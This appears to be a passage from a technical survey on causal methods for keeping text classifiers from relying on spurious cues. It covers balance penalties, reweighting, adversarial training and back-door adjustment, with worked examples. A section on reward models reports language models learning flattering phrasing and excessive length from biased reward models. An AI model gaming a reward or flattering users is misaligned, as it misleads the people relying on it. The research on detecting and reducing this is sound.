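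An invented example shows why conditional balance would be a mistake here. Suppose half of the reviews are about books, all in a warm tone, and half are about clothes, all in a cool tone. Half of the reviews in each category are well argued. A review has a 20% chance of a "helpful" label, plus 30 percentage points if it is well argued and 30 more if it is about a book. Quality of argument is independent of tone, so it satisfies marginal balance. But among the helpful reviews, 62% of the warm ones are well argued, compared with 71% of the cool ones, because cool reviews don't get the 30 points for being about a book. A conditional penalty would therefore penalize the classifier for using the quality of the argument.

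The lower bound applies here too. Warm reviews are labeled helpful 65% of the time and cool ones 35%, so a marginally balanced classifier must have an error rate of at least 15%. But every counterfactually invariant classifier is marginally balanced in this case, so the bound holds for any classifier that ignores the cue and doesn't count against the choice of penalty.

**In the text-to-label direction with selection, conditional balance holds.** Selection means that whether an example enters the data depends on its label and cue. Suppose tone has nothing to do with the votes, but the website deletes half of the cool reviews that readers found unhelpful. If 70% of well-argued reviews and 30% of the others are helpful, and half of all reviews were well argued before the deletion, then 57% of the remaining cool reviews are well argued, compared with 50% of the warm ones, so marginal balance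 fails. Conditional balance holds because, within each label, the website deleted reviews without regard to how well they were argued, which leaves the share of well-argued reviews the same for both tones.

This last result assumes that there is no confounding and that the association between cue and label is *purely spurious*. An association is purely spurious if, given the cue and the part of the text that the cue doesn't influence, the rest of the text carries no further information about the label. Veitch and colleagues mention a plausible violation, in which enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews that really are more helpful. A helpful review with a weak argument is then more likely to be an enthusiastic one, and conditional balance fails.

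The theorem doesn't provide a condition for text-to-label data with both confounding and selection. In the cases it does cover, balance is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance.

Johansson and colleagues needed to know only who received which treatment. To apply the theorem, the analyst must also know whether the label preceded the text and, if the text came first, why the cue correlates with the label. The data set may not contain that information.

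### What invariance guarantees after a shift

A classifier that ignores the cue can still perform poorly on new data. Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which the best invariant classifier on the training data is also the best invariant classifier on the new data. It covers shifts that change the distribution of the confounder or the selection rule but keep the causal structure and the overall share of each label the same. The loss must be squared error or cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

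Nothing more is necessary for the label-to-text direction, as the film reviews show. The chance that a praising review is positive depends on how often positive and negative reviews use praise and on how common each label is. None of these changes when the director starts making bad films, so the chance stays at 80%. The theorem holds the label shares fixed because changing them can make the old classifier wrong. If the share of positive reviews rose from 50% to 90%, the chance that a critical review is positive would rise from 20% to 69%, and the old classifier would misclassify most critical reviews.

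For text-to-label data with selection, the theorem again requires a purely spurious association and no confounding. With confounding and no selection, it requires a purely spurious association and an additive relationship:

label = effect of the core text + effect of the confounder + noise.

In the helpfulness example, a good argument adds 30 percentage points in both categories, so the relationship is additive. If a good argument increased votes only for book reviews, its average effect would depend on the share of reviews that were about books, and a classifier could not learn the right relation for a new mix of products from the old mix.

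This guarantee compares invariant classifiers only with one another. Theorem 4.4 shows that the best invariant classifier also has the lowest worst-case loss of any classifier over all the shifts just described, if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and cue and label overlap. Overlap means that every value of the cue occurs with more than one label.

For any rival to the invariant classifier, the proof constructs a data set on which the rival does worse. A rival that gains from the cue in training must do better than the invariant classifier on certain combinations of cue and label. Because of overlap, each of these combinations has a counterpart with the same cue and a different label, on which the rival does worse. Keeping only the counterparts produces a permissible shift under which the invariant classifier performs better. In the film reviews, a classifier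 that follows the director's name does worse than the invariant one under such a shift, while the wording stays as reliable as before.

The invariant classifier can be too cautious when the association isn't purely spurious. Veitch and colleagues construct a case in which the text contains a feature that appears only when the cue is present and the label is positive. In film reviews, this might be the phrase "his best film yet", if only positive reviews that name the director use it. The phrase correctly identifies a positive review in any data set, but an invariant classifier can't use it because the phrase would disappear if the review didn't name him. Judging a classifier by its worst case is also a demanding standard, and an analyst who knows that the director's reputation will change only slightly may be better off with a classifier that still uses his name a little.

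### Reweighting until cue and label are independent

Instead of choosing a condition that suits the skewed data, one can remove the skew. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each training example with label y and cue z the weight

u(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if label and cue were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the film review example, positive reviews that name the director and negative reviews that don't each make up 45% of the training data, and the other two combinations make up 5% each. If label and cue were independent, all four combinations would make up 25% each, so the weights are 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 for the common combinations and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the rare ones.

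In the weighted data, a praising review is 80% likely to be positive whether or not it names the director, so the name no longer helps predict the label. Half of the reviews in each group now use praising words. The wording therefore satisfies both marginal and conditional balance, and the lower bound on the error drops from 40% to zero.

Weighting adds noise, as in the earlier example of two drugs and two age groups. The effective sample size, (Σu)² / Σu², is again 36% of the actual sample size. The weights also have the same values as in that example, but here they give both cue groups the same mix of labels rather than giving both treatment groups the same mix of ages.

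Makar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, weighting alone is sufficient if the data have the label-to-text structure (though their inputs are images), every combination of label and cue occurs, and the input fully reveals the core signal. The best classifier for the weighted distribution then uses only the core signal, and no other classifier whose error is unaffected by the link between cue and label does better. The cue must be recorded for the training data but need not be for the test data.

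To reduce the noise in finite samples, they add a balance penalty and minimise

weighted training error + α × (MMD between the weighted cue groups)².

Makar and colleagues' penalty is marginal and acts on the representation, as in the 2016 method, which they cite as a source of similar penalties. They justify it differently. Once the weights have made cue and label independent, the core signal should have the same distribution in both groups, so the penalty is compatible with the best classifier. Without the weights, the penalty generally isn't compatible with the best classifier, and they prove that it can then bias the classifier.

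They also show that, for a linear classifier, the penalty helps by limiting the coefficients along the direction in which the two groups' average inputs differ, which leaves the classifier fewer ways to fit noise. If the inputs can vary as much along this direction as along all the others combined, exact balance cuts the upper limit they derive on the classifier's capacity to overfit by 29%, as much as doubling the number of examples would. Another result limits how much the error can grow under a shift, but it assumes that the representation completely determines the label. This assumption does not hold for the film reviews, because their wording does not completely determine their labels.

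The supporting experiments use images. In one, the task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men didn't. Makar and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. They tested on data with the same link between sex and disease and on data with no link:

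| Training method | Same link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best when the link disappeared and lost almost nothing when it remained. These are averages over only five simulations, with standard errors as high as 0.07 for ordinary training, so the ranking of the middle methods is uncertain.

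The conditional penalty's modest result is surprising, since theory supports it for data of this kind. Makar and colleagues suspect that small training batches are the cause. A batch of 100 film reviews would contain about 45 positive reviews that name the director and only five that don't, and a distance estimated from five examples is unreliable. A marginal penalty compares whole groups of about 50, although weighting doesn't add any rare examples.

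### Balanced batches

Sampling can replace weights. If the cue is recorded for each text, each training batch can contain equal numbers of texts from every combination of label and cue. Each positive review without the director's name would then be drawn nine times as often as each one with it, which matches the ratio of the weights 5 and 0.56. The network trains on the same rare reviews repeatedly, so sampling doesn't add new information either.

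Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, developed a version for cues that nobody has recorded. It needs training data from several sources, with a different link between the cue and the label in each. They first train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct inputs from a few hidden variables, and use it to infer the features other than the label that affect the input. From these features they estimate the probability of each label, known in research on treatment effects as a propensity score. They then match each example in a batch with one or more examples that have different labels and propensity scores as close to its own as possible.

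With two labels and exact matches, one partner per example makes the label independent of the hidden features. With ten labels, it takes nine. If a label has a 90% probability given these features, a single partner would lower it only to about 46%, while independence requires 10%. But each additional partner is likely to be a poorer match, so Wang and colleagues treat the number of partners as a compromise between balance and match quality.

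They prove that the best classifier for a perfectly balanced distribution has the lowest worst-case loss across environments. The proof assumes that the effects of the label and the hidden features on the input can be separated. It also assumes that the possible environments are diverse enough that any classifier relying on the link between the label and the hidden features would do worse than guessing in at least one of them. In their experiments, the method outperformed 20 others on DomainBed, but that benchmark consists of image collections, so the results don't show how well an autoencoder would recover cues from text.

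### When reweighting fails

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested what happens when data lack the structure that reweighting assumes. They began with data that have this structure, using digit images with a strip of coloured noise as the cue. A network trained on skewed data reached 94% accuracy on similarly skewed images but 72% when colour and label were independent, with a worst-group accuracy of 38%. Training on balanced data raised accuracy in the independent case to 88% and worst-group accuracy to 84%.

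They then added a second cue, a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced only the colour. Worst-group accuracy was 56%. When only one cue is balanced, the classifier can still use others, and text is likely to contain many.

The result was worse when cue and label jointly determined the colour, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. One colour appeared if either was present, and the other appeared only if both were absent. Balancing the counts of cue and label can't separate them in a feature that mixes the two. According to Schrouff and colleagues, a conditional penalty still works in this case. That seems plausible for digits, whose shape alone reveals the label. But when a review's verdict is vague, discarding a mixed feature such as "his best film yet" could reduce accuracy.

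Schrouff and colleagues studied the text-to-label direction by training BERT to predict helpfulness votes on Amazon reviews. They added an artificial cue by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". When the training data had equal numbers of each label but the cue was still linked to the label, the classifier had 66% accuracy on similar data, 56% on data without the link, and 9% on the worst group. Balancing label and cue jointly raised worst-group accuracy to 40% and accuracy on data without the link to 58%.

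Schrouff and colleagues conclude that balancing makes the classifier robust here but may not produce the best one, because the balanced classifier was 57% accurate on its own training distribution, compared with 66% for the other classifier. This comparison exaggerates the loss, since the other classifier got some of its accuracy from the suffixes. Still, the analysis by Schrouff and colleagues conflicts with a remark by Makar and colleagues, who say their own results extend to other causal structures as long as the association is purely spurious.

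The invented product reviews show how reweighting can interfere with a penalty in the text-to-label direction. Before reweighting, half of the warm reviews and half of the cool ones are well argued. Reweighting makes tone independent of the votes, but afterwards 45% of the warm reviews and 55% of the cool ones are well argued. A marginal penalty would therefore discourage the classifier from using argument quality on the reweighted data, but not on the original data. For this reason, Schrouff and colleagues recommend the marginal penalty without reweighting for text-to-label data with confounding.

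## Training with a balance penalty and the gains measured on text

A network trains on small batches of texts, so the penalty it minimises is an estimate, from the reviews in one batch, of the distance between all the reviews that name the director and all those that don't. On skewed data this estimate can be poor.

### One training step

With a penalty on the predictions, each step goes like this:

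1. Draw a batch of texts for which both the label and the cue are on record.
2. Run the network on each text to get the representation Φ(x) and, from it, a prediction.
3. Compute the usual classification loss from the predictions and the labels.
4. Split the predictions into two groups by cue. For conditional balance, do this separately for each label.
5. Estimate how far apart the groups are, multiply the result by a weight λ and add it to the loss.
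6. Adjust the network's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the total.

The weight λ has the same role as α in the 2016 objective.

Veitch and colleagues apply the penalty to the log-probabilities that the network predicts, and Makar and colleagues apply it to the representation, which is more demanding. Both estimate the distance with MMD from pairwise similarities:

MMD² = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

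The similarity of two scores a and b is usually exp(−(a − b)² / 2γ²). It is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows, and the bandwidth γ sets how quickly. Makar and colleagues use the same formula with weighted averages, in which each text has weight u(y, z).

For example, a batch might contain four film reviews. Two name the director, and the network gives them log-odds of 2 and 1 in favour of "positive". The other two don't, and they get 0 and −1. With γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.80 within each group (counting each review's similarity of 1 to itself) and 0.22 between the groups, so the estimate of MMD² is about 1.16. If the second pair had also scored 2 and 1, all three averages would be 0.80 and the estimate would be zero.

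Now suppose the first three reviews are positive and the last is negative. The classification loss averages 0.36, and with λ = 0.1 the marginal penalty raises the total to 0.48. The conditional penalty is harder to compute. Comparing the one positive review that lacks the director's name with the two that include it gives an MMD² of 1.06. The only negative review also lacks the name, so there is no negative review to compare it with.

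The bandwidth γ matters as much as λ. With γ = 10, the marginal estimate for the same four reviews drops from 1.16 to 0.04. When γ is much larger than the differences between scores, MMD² is close to the squared difference between the groups' mean scores divided by γ², here 2²/10². A wide kernel therefore mostly matches means, as the linear discrepancy did, and needs a large λ to have any effect. Veitch and colleagues used a bandwidth of 10 and tried values of λ up to 128. A λ from one paper is therefore not a reliable choice for a model with a different kernel.

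### Why rare combinations make the penalty noisy

Even if two groups have exactly the same distribution, the estimate is above zero on average, because each text is perfectly similar to itself. For groups of m and n texts, the average is

(1/m + 1/n) × (1 − s),

where s is the expected similarity of two randomly chosen texts. In a batch of 100 film reviews, the first factor is 0.04 for the marginal penalty. For the conditional penalty, the factors for the two labels add up to 0.44, or eleven times as much. One can remove this excess by leaving out each text's similarity to itself, but the conditional estimate still varies a lot from batch to batch.

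The excess also misdirects training, because the network can reduce it by making all its predictions more alike (raising s), even when the groups are already balanced.

Small batches make this worse. A batch of 32 film reviews contains, on average, 1.6 positive reviews without the director's name and 1.6 negative reviews with it. In 35% of such batches, at least one of these combinations is missing.

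Veitch and colleagues had much easier conditions. They trained on batches of 1,024 and, in their Amazon experiments, the rarer combinations each made up 15% of the data instead of 5%. A typical conditional comparison was therefore between about 154 and 358 reviews, and the two factors add up to only 0.02. These conditions probably help explain why the conditional penalty worked better for them than for Makar and colleagues, who suspected that their small batches had weakened it. The results of Veitch and colleagues may therefore not carry over to a classifier trained on small batches with a stronger cue.

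### Choosing λ without data from the shifted domain

Ordinary validation doesn't work for choosing λ. In validation reviews from the same source as the training reviews, the director's name still predicts the label better than the wording does, so a model with little or no penalty scores best.

Makar and colleagues choose a model in two steps. First they compute the weighted MMD on several held-out parts of the training data and reject every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero. Then they pick the best-performing model from those that remain. They use held-out data because a network can overfit the penalty, just as it can overfit the labels, and the groups then look more alike in training than they are. This procedure is weak when there are few rare examples, because a noisy MMD rarely differs significantly from zero, and an unbalanced model can pass the test because there are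 too few data to detect the imbalance.

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, simulate the shift instead. They repeatedly draw pairs of subsamples from the training data, giving the link between cue and label a different strength in each, then train on one subsample and validate on the other. Their score for a setting is

mean F1 − (1/c) × standard deviation of F1,

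where F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, and c sets how much average performance counts relative to stability. They developed this for a different method, but it would work for λ too.

The limit is again the number of rare examples. Among 1,000 film reviews, about 100 have a rare combination of label and cue. A validation set in which the name agrees with the label only 10% of the time can include those 100 and only 11 of the others. If the shift doesn't change the texts within each combination, one can instead measure accuracy on each of the four combinations without subsampling, since the accuracy under any new link between name and label is a weighted average of those four accuracies. The size of the smallest group still limits how reliable this estimate is.

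### Experiments with BERT

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with the marginal penalty, the conditional penalty or neither, over a range of λ values. They derive the penalties from counterfactual invariance and cite neither the 2016 paper by Johansson and colleagues nor its sequel by Shalit and colleagues.

**An artificial cue.** They started from 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, cut to the first 20 tokens, and predicted whether the rating was high or low. In each review, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes, chosen at random, to "the" and one other common word ("a" according to the main text, "and" according to the appendix). They subsampled the reviews so that the suffix agreed with the label 30% of the time, which left 13,315 for training. Because they had added the cue themselves, they could switch it without changing anything else in the review.

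Switching the suffix changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. That would be about 52 and 104 of the 3,699 test reviews. Here the reviewer forms an opinion before writing the text, so the conditional penalty is the right choice in theory. It had little effect on accuracy.

A low rate of changed predictions is not enough by itself, because a classifier that labels every review positive never changes its predictions. Strong marginal penalties made the predicted probabilities insensitive to the suffix, but also made accuracy very low. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because 30% of the reviews with one suffix are positive and 70% with the other, so any marginally balanced classifier must get at least 20% of the reviews wrong.

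The Amazon experiments with sentiment as a natural cue used the star rating as a proxy for sentiment and again trained the classifiers at 30% agreement. In the label-to-text version, the label was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually lack. In the text-to-label version, the label was whether readers had found the review helpful.

Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply in both versions as the association reversed. The penalty that suited the causal direction gave the best accuracy on the shifted test sets and made predictions less sensitive to swapped adjectives. With this penalty, accuracy at the original 30% was somewhat lower, as expected when a classifier gives up a useful cue. A marginal penalty made the classifier trained on the category data more sensitive to such edits.

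In the helpfulness experiment, Veitch and colleagues controlled the association between sentiment and helpfulness by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. A review counted as helpful if its votes exceeded the threshold, as 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones did in training. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because the shift came from changing the definition of "helpful" and not from a change in readers or products. Swapping adjectives is also a crude edit, since a review can express its sentiment in many other ways.

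**Negation in MNLI.** In this collection of sentence pairs, annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, and they often used a word like "not" to write a contradiction. The cue was whether the second sentence contained such a word. Veitch and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy over the six combinations of three labels and two cue values. They describe the improvement from the conditional penalty as dramatic, while overall accuracy fell only mildly. The marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy over ordinary training. When λ was too large, the network trained with the conditional penalty gave every pair the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

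This is the most convincing of the three tests because the annotators produced the cue without any intervention by the researchers. But all three tests used the same 2018 language model, and their cues were already on record or easy to detect. The researchers compared models across the whole range of λ, so the results show the gains available when λ is chosen well.

### An adversary instead of a distance

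The other common way to enforce balance is adversarial training, as in *Topics to Avoid*. While a second model learns to recover the cue from the representation, the encoder learns to prevent it:

encoder's loss = loss on the label − λ × adversary's loss on the cue.

In practice, a *gradient reversal layer* sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so the same update improves the adversary and changes the encoder to make the adversary's predictions harder. If no possible adversary could do better than guessing, the representation would have the same distribution in both groups, which is marginal balance. Giving the adversary the label as well makes the target conditional balance.

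Training defeats only one adversary, which doesn't establish that "no possible adversary" could succeed. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) shows how misleading success against one adversary can be. It uses SNLI, an earlier collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. For each pair, the model must decide whether a premise, such as "A man is doing tricks on a skateboard", supports or contradicts a hypothesis, such as "Nobody is doing tricks". A classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets about 69% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

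No single cue explains this, so Belinkov and colleagues trained an adversary to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, without specifying a cue, and trained the hypothesis encoder to prevent it. The method therefore removes whatever in a hypothesis gives away the label, which is related to balancing two groups of texts but different from it.

By the end of training the adversary did badly, and test accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%. Belinkov and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis representations. This classifier did almost as well as one trained on hypotheses without any adversary, so the representations still contained most of the information. Even an encoder with random weights let a classifier reach 63%, perhaps because the word vectors fed into the encoder already carry so much of that information. The adversarial training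 never changed those vectors.

A second version of the method removed more bias than the first by replacing some premises with random ones and penalising the network for still getting the original label right. At one setting, the network predicted "contradiction" 43% to 88% less often for hypotheses with telltale words such as "sleeping" or "nobody". But test accuracy fell to 78.3% in the version that did best on validation data, and other settings had no consistent effect on predictions for hypotheses with those words.

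The same team tested whether the methods help on other data. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derive both versions from a different goal, which is to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. By Bayes' rule,

log P(premise | hypothesis, label) = log P(label | premise, hypothesis) − log P(label | hypothesis) + constant,

if premise and hypothesis are unrelated when the label is unknown. A model that gets the label right from the hypothesis alone gains nothing, because the second term cancels the first. That second term is what the adversary estimates.

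In a toy data set, a premise entailed a hypothesis if both began with the same letter, and every entailed hypothesis in the training data also ended in "c". A classifier trained the ordinary way relied on the "c" and scored 50% without it. The adversarial classifier scored either 100% or 50% at nearly every setting, depending on whether the adversary had enough weight.

The results were much weaker on real data. Trained on SNLI and tested on 12 other test sets, the adversarial classifier beat ordinary training on nine, but eight of those gains were under two percentage points and the ninth was 6.5. The version with random premises beat it on only five of the 12. That version gained as much as 31 points on one of them but lost an average of 11 points on SNLI. Both versions did worse than ordinary training on a harder subset of SNLI that was meant to contain fewer telltale words.

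Even these gains are optimistic estimates of robustness to an unknown shift, because Belinkov and colleagues chose the best of 36 combinations of settings for each target using labelled development data, nearly always from the target itself. Such data isn't available before a shift happens. The small gains also partly reflect how much each target's biases differ from those of SNLI. The largest gain was on a data set where SNLI's telltale features were especially misleading, while MNLI, whose biases resemble SNLI's, showed little improvement.

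### Back-door adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta reach robustness without any balance penalty. They borrow *back-door adjustment*, a standard way to control for a confounding variable in causal research. In training, a logistic regression sees the words x and the cue z. At test time the cue is unknown, so the classifier averages over its possible values:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over all values of z.

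In the film reviews, suppose training puts all the weight of the director's name on the separate input z. The prediction for a praising review is then 64%, the average of the probability of a positive label with the name (97%) and without it (31%). For a critical review it is 36%, the average of 69% and 3%. The classifier now follows the wording and is right on 80% of reviews both before and after the shift. It is less confident than it should be, since it gives praising reviews a 64% chance of being positive when 80% of them are.

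However, the word features also contain the director's name, and nothing in the formula stops the classifier from using it there. Regularisation penalises large coefficients, so if one strong feature already explains the label, the coefficients of weaker features that overlap with it tend to stay small. Landeiro and Culotta rely on this side effect and strengthen it by coding the cue as 10 instead of 1. A coefficient one-tenth as large then has the same influence but adds one-hundredth as much to the regularisation term, so the cue's weight moves to z.

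In addition to the balance penalty, the 2016 method of Johansson and colleagues enters the treatment as a separate input. In a text classifier, this design would let the model simply return the cue, but averaging over both cue values at test time prevents that. Of these two components, the BERT experiments of Veitch and colleagues use only the penalty and Landeiro and Culotta use only the separate input, so neither tests the 2016 objective itself on text classification.

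In their main experiment, Landeiro and Culotta again used Twitter with gender as the cue, and predicted whether each of 6,000 users lived in New York or Los Angeles. Under strong shifts, back-door adjustment with the stronger coding was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. With no shift, it lost about two points. Discarding data until every combination of label and cue was equally common worked just as well here. But on IMDb film reviews, with the horror genre as the cue, discarding data was around ten points worse than the other methods, because positive reviews of horror films were rare and balancing left few examples.

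They also tested shifts that occurred naturally. They trained classifiers to predict the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with healthcare as the topic cue. The training tweets were from late 2013, and the test tweets ran up to August 2016. The correlation between topic and party changed by at most about 0.4, far less than in the controlled experiments, but the F1 score of ordinary logistic regression still fell from 0.785 with no shift to 0.64 at the largest shift. Back-door adjustment scored about eight points higher at that shift.

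In a more abrupt case, the task was to tell Liberal from Conservative speakers in the Canadian Parliament, and the cue was whether the speaker's party was in government. The Liberals governed in the training data and the Conservatives in the test data, so the cue reversed completely. With only five examples from the new parliament, throwing away most of the old data worked best. Back-door adjustment worked better than that once there were 58 examples.

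The method can also reduce accuracy slightly. This happened when adjusting for the reviewer's gender on Yelp reviews, because the texts contained so little information about gender that there was no dependence to remove. Landeiro and Culotta did not compare back-door adjustment with a balance penalty. They also used logistic regression on word counts, and a large network that computes its own features from the text might not move the cue's weight to the separate input as readily.

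### Balance penalties in reward models

More recent work applies the same penalties to *reward models*. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one, then use the scores to fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. It is in effect a text classifier, since the probability that it assigns to the first response being the better one is

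exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. It can also pick up cues. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to score length, and the language model then learns to write at length.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the penalty from Veitch and colleagues to the scores. For a cue with many values, such as length, they sort the responses into bins and add up the MMD between every pair of bins. They test a marginal version and a conditional version, which compares preferred responses only with preferred ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones.

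In an experiment on flattery, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response in 80% of the training pairs and in front of the rejected one in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, Llama-3 with eight billion parameters used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of the test prompts. That share fell to 63% with the marginal penalty and 20% with the conditional one. The ranking fits the theory, because the researchers added the phrase based on which response was preferred, so the label influenced the text.

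The reduction is large, but the experiment measures a phrasing habit more than flattery. In every prompt, the user suggests the correct answer and asks for confirmation, so the phrase is always true. A model could stop using the phrase and still agree with users who are wrong.

A second experiment is closer to the film reviews. Wang and colleagues turned sentiment classification into a preference task, with the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong one as the rejected response. They filtered the training data so that every positive review was tied to one concept, such as food in Yelp reviews. The bias score measures how much the mention of a concept shifts the predictions towards "positive" or "negative". These are averages over three concepts per data set, ignoring the direction of the bias:

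| Data | Reward model | Accuracy, concept mentioned | Accuracy, concept absent | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | ordinary | 70% | 69% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | marginal penalty | 98% | 97% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | conditional penalty | 99% | 98% | 0.6 |
| IMDb | ordinary | 74% | 74% | 18.2 |
| IMDb | marginal penalty | 88% | 88% | 11.7 |
| IMDb | conditional penalty | 58% | 61% | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | ordinary | 67% | 59% | 9.9 |
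| Amazon shoes | marginal penalty | 65% | 58% | 2.3 |
| Amazon shoes | conditional penalty | 82% | 84% | 1.8 |

Both penalties reduced the bias on all three data sets, but their effect on accuracy was erratic. On reviews that mention the concept, the conditional penalty raised accuracy by 28 points on Yelp but lowered it by 16 on IMDb. The theory doesn't explain this difference. Every review appears once with a preferred answer and once with a rejected one, so the concept is independent of which answer is preferred. A perfect reward model would therefore satisfy both kinds of balance, so neither penalty should reduce accuracy.

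The ordinary reward model is also suspiciously weak. It scores about 70% even on reviews that don't mention the concept, whereas Landeiro and Culotta got an F1 score of 0.95 on Yelp sentiment with logistic regression when there was no shift. Some of the gain from the penalties may therefore come from more stable training. Reinforcement learning also adds variation between the reward model and the final accuracy.

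On questions that mention or imply a person's race, gender or age, the average measure of discrimination fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into 60 demographic bins, which gives 1,770 pairs to compare. Few bins can have many examples in any one batch, so the penalty must have been noisy.

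*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses an adversary in place of MMD. It splits the representation into a causal part, which predicts the preference, and a non-causal part. Gradient reversal removes information about the reward from the non-causal part, and another loss term trains the two parts to retain enough information to reconstruct the original representation. Earlier adversarial methods do almost the reverse, removing the cue from the part that makes the prediction.

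### Cues that nobody recorded, and larger language models

All the methods that compare groups need someone to record the cue. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Causal Representation Learning*, try to avoid this requirement. They compute two representations of each text, one from the language model before fine-tuning and one from after, and learn features on which the two agree. They assume that the core signal is common to both representations, while the influence of the cue differs. A second set of features describes short stretches of the text. At prediction time, the classifier combines a text's shared features with the local features of other texts in the batch and averages the results, to reduce the influence of a cue in the text on its predicted label.

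They borrowed the design of the artificial cue in "and" and "the" from Veitch and colleagues, with a 90% link to the sentiment of Yelp and Amazon reviews in training. A third test labelled each review with the platform it came from. The table gives F1 scores when the link stays at 90% and when it falls to 10%:

| Data and method | Link 90% | Link 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, ordinary fine-tuning | 93 | 49 |
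| Yelp, causal fine-tuning | 93 | 58 |
| Amazon, ordinary fine-tuning | 92 | 49 |
| Amazon, causal fine-tuning | 92 | 56 |
| Platform cue, ordinary fine-tuning | 91 | 38 |
| Platform cue, averaged weights | 91 | 47 |
| Platform cue, causal fine-tuning | 91 | 49 |

Causal fine-tuning gains seven to eleven points after the shift and loses almost nothing before it. But a classifier that ignored the cue would score about the same before and after the shift, and the causally fine-tuned one still drops by at least 34 points. On the platform cue, it beats averaging the network's weights from several moments in training, a simple technique with no causal theory behind it, by less than two points. Yu and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning caught up with enough training data.

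In existing tests, newer and larger language models still rely on such cues. Llama-3 did so in Wang and colleagues' experiments, as did Llama 3.1 in Sakib and colleagues' hospital-note experiment. The hospital notes show a different kind of failure, because the researchers did not create the link between gender and disease in a training set, and a balance penalty can only act on a link in the data the model trains on. Both models are too small to show how much the most capable models of 2026 depend on such cues.

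## Estimating word effects and generating counterfactual texts

A balance penalty can help with the film reviews only if someone suspects that the director's name is a misleading cue and records which reviews contain it. Other researchers also reason about counterfactuals but work directly with the words in the texts. Some estimate each word's effect on the label and let the classifier rely on the words that affect it. Others write texts that the training data lack, such as negative reviews that name the director, and train on those too.

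### Words as treatments

Here the treatment T is whether a text contains a certain word, the covariates X are the rest of the text instead of the patient's record, and the outcome Y is the label. The word's effect on a text is the difference between the label with the word and the label without it. In a film review, "boring" should have a large effect and "Spielberg" should have none, even if both words correlate with the label in the data.

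As with patients, we see only one of the two outcomes, and simply comparing texts with and without the word is misleading. In online comments, "kill" tends to appear near other violent words, so comments that contain it are often toxic partly because of those words.

The idea that a word affects a label suits some labels better than others. If a reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text, no word has any effect on the label, since deleting "boring" afterwards doesn't make the reviewer like the film. Words affect the label only when a reader assigns it from the text. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) builds this assumption into its causal graph, where annotators judge the complete text. The assumption describes toxicity labels well. It is false for star ratings but still useful, because someone who read the edited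 review would usually guess a different rating.

### Finding the words that matter

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) identify causal words by searching the training data for pairs of texts that resemble an experiment. They first fit a logistic regression on the words and keep those with large coefficients. For each text containing one of these words, they delete the word and look for a text with the opposite label that is almost the same after one of its own high-coefficient words is deleted. They measure similarity with BERT representations. For example, "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book" with a similarity of 0.977. They count a word as causal if its best match anywhere in the data scores above 0.95.

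On IMDB film reviews, this procedure selected 32 words, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them. On Kindle book reviews, it selected 23 words, and they agreed with 19. But the annotators had found 76 causal words among the Kindle candidates, so the matching missed three-quarters of them.

It also requires less than an effect estimate would, because one close pair is enough. Wang and Culotta's example of a cue is "free", which is common in negative book reviews. If the data contained a negative "This was a free book" and a positive "This was a great book", "free" would probably pass as causal.

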